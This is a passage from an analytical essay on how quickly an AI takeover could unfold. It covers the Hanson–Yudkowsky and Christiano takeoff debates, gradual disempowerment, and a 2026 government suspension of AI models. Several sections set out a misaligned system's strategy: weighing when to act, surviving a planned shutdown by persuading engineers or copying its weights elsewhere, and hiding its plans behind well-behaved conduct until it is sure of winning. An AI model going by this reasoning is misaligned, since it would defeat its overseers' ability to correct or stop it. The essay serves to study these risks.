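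A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of success on its first night and would have a 90 percent chance after a year of preparation. Let *h* be the risk each month that someone shuts it down or a rival overtakes it. Waiting is better if

0.9 × (1 − *h*)¹² > 0.1,

which holds as long as *h* is below about 17 percent. Even a system in considerable danger should wait, if preparation helps that much.

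Rival AIs are the most common reason for haste in the published stories. Sable's maker is only a few months ahead of its competitors, and some of their laboratories have no internet connection through which Sable could sabotage them. Another AI might demand half of Sable's gains or destroy it, so Sable releases its virus before it is sure that it has to. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes an even closer race, with two companies only a month behind the leader. For six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, Bostrom found that the gap between the leading country and the next ranged from about one month to five years. Deadlines like these would push a system to act within weeks or months, and hours would matter only if a rival were extremely close behind.

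A planned shutdown is a better reason to act overnight. If the engineers intend to delete the system at nine in the morning, or to retrain it in a way that would change its goals, its chance of success after nine may be close to zero, so a 10 percent chance before then would be worth taking. But the system only has to survive past nine, not take over the world by then. It could, for example, persuade the engineers to postpone the retraining or get a copy of itself onto computers elsewhere.

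Copying the system would also take time, though it could be done in a night. SuperSummary gives the size of Sable's file as eight terabytes, which would take nearly 18 hours to send at one gigabit per second and just under two hours at ten gigabits per second. The copy would then need somewhere to run, which in the story means about 2,000 specialised chips. One compliant engineer and a fast connection might be enough for the system to escape, and it would then have much less reason to hurry.

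## Whether gradual integration gives people time to respond

Many people who doubt the overnight scenario accept that AI may one day be far more capable than any human. They expect it to get there by degrees, after years in which offices, schools and ministries have used weaker versions and found out what goes wrong with them. Their case has four steps:

1. Weaker systems come before stronger ones.
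2. People use the weaker systems widely.
3. Those systems fail or misbehave in ways that people can see and survive.
4. People learn from the failures and build defences before a much more dangerous system arrives.

The first step is that capability will not jump suddenly. The other three make the rest of the takeover harder. For example, a company that has already caught an AI assistant lying to its staff will check the next one more carefully, and its bank may have its own AI tools for spotting odd requests. If all four steps hold, the world will be prepared for any superintelligence that appears. But like the takeover scenario, this argument depends on every one of its steps. Two long debates with Yudkowsky, in 2008 and 2021, were mostly about the first step.

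### Hanson and the lone project

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of 2008 arguing on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson argued from how technologies usually develop. A new technology appears in many incompatible varieties, as cars once ran on steam as well as petrol, until people find out which work best. After that, most builders follow common standards, and improvements spread through sales, copying and leaks. Someone who starts from scratch rarely beats a group that shares. Hanson also thought that a capable AI would need both a clever design and an enormous amount of content, more than one team could produce. He therefore expected that AI projects would tend to advance together.

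Yudkowsky answered that AI systems would have great difficulty trading what they had learned. Two systems of different design that each saw an apple for the first time would form concepts of it in incompatible formats. A new project would find it easier to have its system learn everything again than to buy knowledge from a rival. A project with a much better design could then keep its lead, because the others would have little they could share.

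Events since then have not fully supported either side. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, yet today's models are made in a fairly similar way. But the data was a huge store of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content, and several companies have built similar models. In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's model Fable 5 after outside researchers got it to find some software flaws. Anthropic describes its more restricted model, Mythos 5, as better than any other at finding and exploiting such flaws, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable 5 found.

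The two also disagreed about timescales. Yudkowsky argued that a jump within a week should surprise nobody, because nothing makes the timescale of human life special. A processor that takes two billion steps a second takes 10¹⁵ steps in about six days and 10¹⁹ in about 160 years. Those totals are only four orders of magnitude apart, so a runaway would probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, which means it would take less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it only works for someone who knows almost nothing about how AI improves. There is now a good deal of evidence about that. Training runs take weeks or months, and generations of models follow one another within a year or so, so the actual pace falls in the range that this argument implies is unlikely.

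Hanson's alternative was still fast. He thought a transition of several years might lead to a world economy that doubled every week to every month. At one doubling a month, the economy would be 4,096 times as large after a year, and a law that took parliament a year to pass would be out of date by the time it passed. If Hanson is right, people have less reason to fear a single project, but they may still have very little time to respond.

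Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again at the trading firm Jane Street. In his account of the evening, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that one team could find an innovation that would take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, with 20 fewer people taking a side. A reader of the account objected that Hanson's reasoning suits companies better than governments, which can start with a large share of the world's researchers and are better at keeping secrets. The first American and Soviet nuclear tests were four years apart, which would be a very long lead in AI.

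### Four years before one

In 2018, Christiano argued for the gradualist side and made a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that summarizes the later debate, quotes this prediction.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of about 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano is therefore predicting several years of faster world growth than anyone alive has seen, followed by a year of much faster growth. The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the prediction could hardly fail, because whenever output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four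 years ending then.

Christiano's main reason for expecting a gradual takeoff is that it is nearly always easier to build a slightly worse version of something, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be worth a fortune (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Competition for those profits should lead companies to build the intermediate systems first. The same applies to the feedback loop in AI research, where a system that is mediocre at improving AI should arrive before one that is great at it. Christiano isn't certain, and gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

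Past economic growth mostly supports his view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled in some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since, even during the Industrial Revolution. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, so these exceptions may not mean much. The record also covers only human economies, so it may not apply well to AI.

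World output can also be a poor warning signal. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on world output until late in the process. In an invented example, AI starts at 0.1 percent of world output, and its output quadruples every year while everything else stays the same. After three years, AI's output has grown 64-fold, but world output is up by only 6 percent. The first one-year doubling of world output starts about four and a half years in, some six months before any four-year doubling is complete. By Christiano's test, this would be a fast takeoff, although AI grew at the same rate throughout and anybody watching the AI companies would have had years of warning.

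Christiano's prediction is less likely to come true if superintelligence arrives soon. If it arrived next year and output doubled in the year after that, the four-year doubling he predicts would need to be well under way already, but the world economy is still growing by only a few percent a year. Someone who accepts Cotra's naive extrapolation should therefore expect his prediction to fail, even if each model is only somewhat better than the last.

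### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky doesn't expect anything like 19 percent growth, because he thinks the economy would stay on its usual path until an AI ended it. His argument depends less on how AI improves than on what slows its use. By his account, people could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. An AI that designed one in an hour would barely change when anyone got it. Building far more houses would also make the world richer, but the law often forbids it, and Yudkowsky expects the law to forbid AIs from building them too. However, a system trying to take power wouldn't wait for legal approval.

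More and Yudkowsky both think human institutions will slow AI down. More concludes that a superintelligence would have to fit in with them, but Yudkowsky concludes that they will hold back only the weaker and more law-abiding systems, which are the ones people could have learned from.

Yudkowsky also thinks that small improvements can have enormous effects once they cross a threshold. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, about 45 neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, there are about 22 billion. An almost critical pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but its output would not have warned anyone who judged by it.

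The comparison to a nuclear pile leaves out the human researchers. A pile below the threshold dies down, but AI below the threshold keeps improving because people keep working on it, with increasing help from the AI itself. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That speedup looks like Christiano's mediocre stage, and it came before any runaway. It doesn't show how long the stage will last, and Yudkowsky thinks it could be a month, or even an hour.

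His best argument that the warning would be short is that an AI would act only if it were sure of hiding everything it was doing. One that could hide 95 percent would expect to be caught and would not try anything. An AI that was sure of hiding everything might come along only two hours later, and in the meantime people would see an unusually well-behaved assistant. The Astral Codex Ten summary gives an example with made-up IQs, in which a system at 200, doubling every six months, thinks it will need 800 to build a weapon that nobody can stop. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year.

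If this is right, the failures that people are supposed to learn from never happen, yet some already have. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in July 2026 had little success and left plenty of evidence behind. Evidently, some weaker systems don't wait until they are certain of winning. But people can only count the systems they catch, so they would see a record full of clumsy ones whether or not careful ones also existed.

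Much of the 2021 argument was about the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in design can suddenly make a mind useful at almost everything. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a large and easy gain was still available. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares this to a company with brilliant products but no sales department, whose sales leap overnight when it finally sets one up. AI companies, by contrast, are trying as hard as they can to make their systems useful, so they should have found most such gains already.

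Christiano's argument is more convincing because he explains why the leap happened and why it need not happen again. His argument is weaker for abilities that companies aren't trying to build. No company openly tries to make a system that is good at deceiving its own staff, and a skill that nobody trains or measures could improve substantially before anyone noticed.

### Slow adoption and quick replacement

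The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case that change will be gradual, treating AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects its transforming effects to unfold "over decades". He thinks people have work to do on catastrophic risks but are on track. He wants governments to make society more resilient and to help useful AI spread.

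Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains the three stages behind this forecast. Invention is making a better language model. Innovation is turning the model into something useful, such as a tool for legal research. Diffusion is getting law firms in general to use the tool, which means changing how they work. This stage is usually the slow one. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent progress in generative AI has been invention, with a little innovation and not much diffusion so far.

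Radiology is a good example of the delay. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made the prediction. He has since withdrawn it. The clinic adopted the technology eagerly but did not replace its radiologists, perhaps because they do much besides reading scans.

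Gradual integration is less reassuring than it looks if the takeover works by persuasion. The manipulator only has to get a radiologist to listen to it, not replace them, and people can start listening to a system long before their employer has reorganised around it.

New models also spread much faster than new technologies. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Presumably most of them hadn't used it yet, and it reached so many only because they already had accounts, apps and office software built around earlier versions. These took years to put in place, but after that the company could replace the underlying model in an afternoon. Slow adoption therefore delays the first useful AI far more than it delays later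 ones, including a superintelligence.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two computer scientists, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems fair, because decades of slow adoption would be evidence about how companies buy software, but only weak evidence about what a system could do if it no longer depended on companies buying it.

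Gradual integration makes people more likely to have encountered a persuasive machine, but also more likely to trust one. Campaign chatbots have to write to strangers, whereas an assistant's users write to it first and often ask for advice. If a system had 200 million users and could persuade only one in 10,000 of them to do it an odd favour, it would have 20,000 helpers. But all those conversations would run through the company's computers, where monitoring might catch them, and the users would include journalists, police officers and other people likely to ask questions.

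### A lead that grows as progress speeds up

Even if every project improves gradually, one may end up far ahead. Kokotajlo has argued that a slow takeoff could still give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, because the importance of a lead depends on how much progress can be made in that time.

If capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability starts doubling every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The gap widens without a sudden jump by either project, and the rival is still on the same curve six months behind. The leader may also stop selling its best systems once they are worth more to it as researchers than as products, which would leave rivals less to copy.

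Hanson would answer that a lead shrinks as staff change jobs and spies steal files, and that a rival saves a lot of time just by knowing that something is possible. If the lead had fallen to two weeks by the time capability was doubling every month, the leader would again be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. The dispute therefore depends on whether the lead shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, and nobody has good evidence about that.

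Companies keep some of their best AI systems from the public. Besides its unreleased models, Anthropic had Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and gave it only to a small number of trusted partners. There are sensible safety reasons for this, but it means the public practices on weaker systems than the ones that would matter most. The argument that gradual integration gives people time to respond relies on that practice.

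### When integration is the danger

People who hold the gradual view usually think integration protects people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that integration could itself cause people to lose control, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a plot or a single dominant system.

Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse orders. Votes and laws matter, but part of their force comes from this need for people's cooperation. If AI does more of the work, the need shrinks. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to worry about its voters, and those companies can spend some of their money on shaping laws and public debate. Each step may look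 sensible to the people who take it, since a firm that refuses to automate loses business to firms that automate.

An earlier forum post, *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, had raised a similar worry about Hanson's peaceful future. It grants that many organisations would share ideas and that AI would advance everywhere at once, but asks what happens as keeping humans alive becomes a less and less profitable use of resources. Hanson relies on property rights to protect people, arguing that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves and would hesitate to weaken those laws by robbing humans. The post counters with the example of farmers, who displaced nomads by force. Yudkowsky had made a sharper reply in 2008, arguing that AIs that could inspect one another's source code would have no trouble agreeing on a new legal system that left humans out.

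Hanson's protection depends on AIs being unable to make such an agreement, and it's hard to see why they would stay unable. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because people who see their influence shrinking can still vote for limits before they lose it. The process they describe takes years or decades, so it doesn't support the idea of a takeover within hours. But it does suggest how a country could gradually reach the position described at the start, where AI already runs the payrolls and the power grid and a takeover needs only hours.

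### Seven hours in June

The events of June 2026 show how fast a government and an AI company can respond. At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported the shutdown by 12.25 a.m.

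| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the models' release to the order | 3 days |
| From the order to the announcement that Anthropic was switching them off | At most about 7 hours |
| From the order to approval for some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| From the order to the end of the export controls | 18 days |
| From the order to Fable 5's return, on 1 July | 19 days |

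The seven-hour response is evidence that governments can sometimes act within a day. It would have been fast enough to interrupt the invented 12½-hour plan in the previous section.

The government could act quickly partly because it used a power it already had; passing a new law would have taken far longer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) gives as the most likely basis a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about shipments of chips to China, but never one so broad. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision, and that an official told Congress none had to. The department could therefore act alone by sending the company a letter, and the company obeyed.

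Officials acted within hours, but the concern may not have called for it. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The outside researchers, from Amazon, had got round Fable 5's safeguards to make it find the flaws. Anthropic says the flaws were minor, and that nearly all new releases would stop if the government held everyone to the same standard. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but its tests of the other models are at least a specific answer, and the government had published no reasons.

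Events then went more as the gradual view would predict. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, and government researchers had tested it. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, set up a team to watch for reports of such methods around the clock, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". DW reports that the government meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

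All this was a response to people misusing a model, a problem that an outside team had found and reported. A system hiding its own plans would not report them. The order also dealt with who could use the models, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its American staff had to stop running them inside the company, where the overnight scenario begins. The order worked because the models ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so a similar order would not shut down a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

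### Time, ability and will

People can have plenty of time and still not respond. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that during the Covid pandemic, governments let regulators keep to a leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He expects much the same with AI, where a crisis may finally make everyone take the danger seriously without leading them to do anything useful about it. This is a little unfair to the regulators, who authorised the first Covid vaccines within about a year, far faster than usual. But they could do so because people already knew how to make and test vaccines, whereas people may not know what to test for in a deceptive AI.

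*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a month during a gradual takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments, which tend to regulate after the event, have events to respond to. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the systems behave in experiments as they would elsewhere, and that a month is still long enough for a government to draft a rule and apply it.

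Gradual integration gives people time to respond but can also make them less willing to do so. In June the government was able to withdraw two models that had been out for three days, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models. Switching off a system that ran hospital records and wages would be a much harder decision, and whoever made it would want to be very sure. Anthropic has already announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Agreements like this give people more experience with AI, but they also add reasons not to turn it off.

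A law could give people more time to respond. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In the earlier runaway example, the last three doublings of capability took about 30 hours. If each doubling counted as a much stronger model, two 60-day waits between them would stretch those 30 hours to about four months. Such a law would prevent an overnight takeoff at any company that obeyed it.

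But the 60-day rule would have to become law and cover the companies that matter, including those in other countries. Someone would have to define "much stronger", and a company could make many small improvements to the software around a finished model without reaching the limit. The company would also have to know how strong its model was. If Yudkowsky is right about concealment, a dangerous system would try to look like a modest improvement, and testers could spend all 60 days on it and find nothing wrong.
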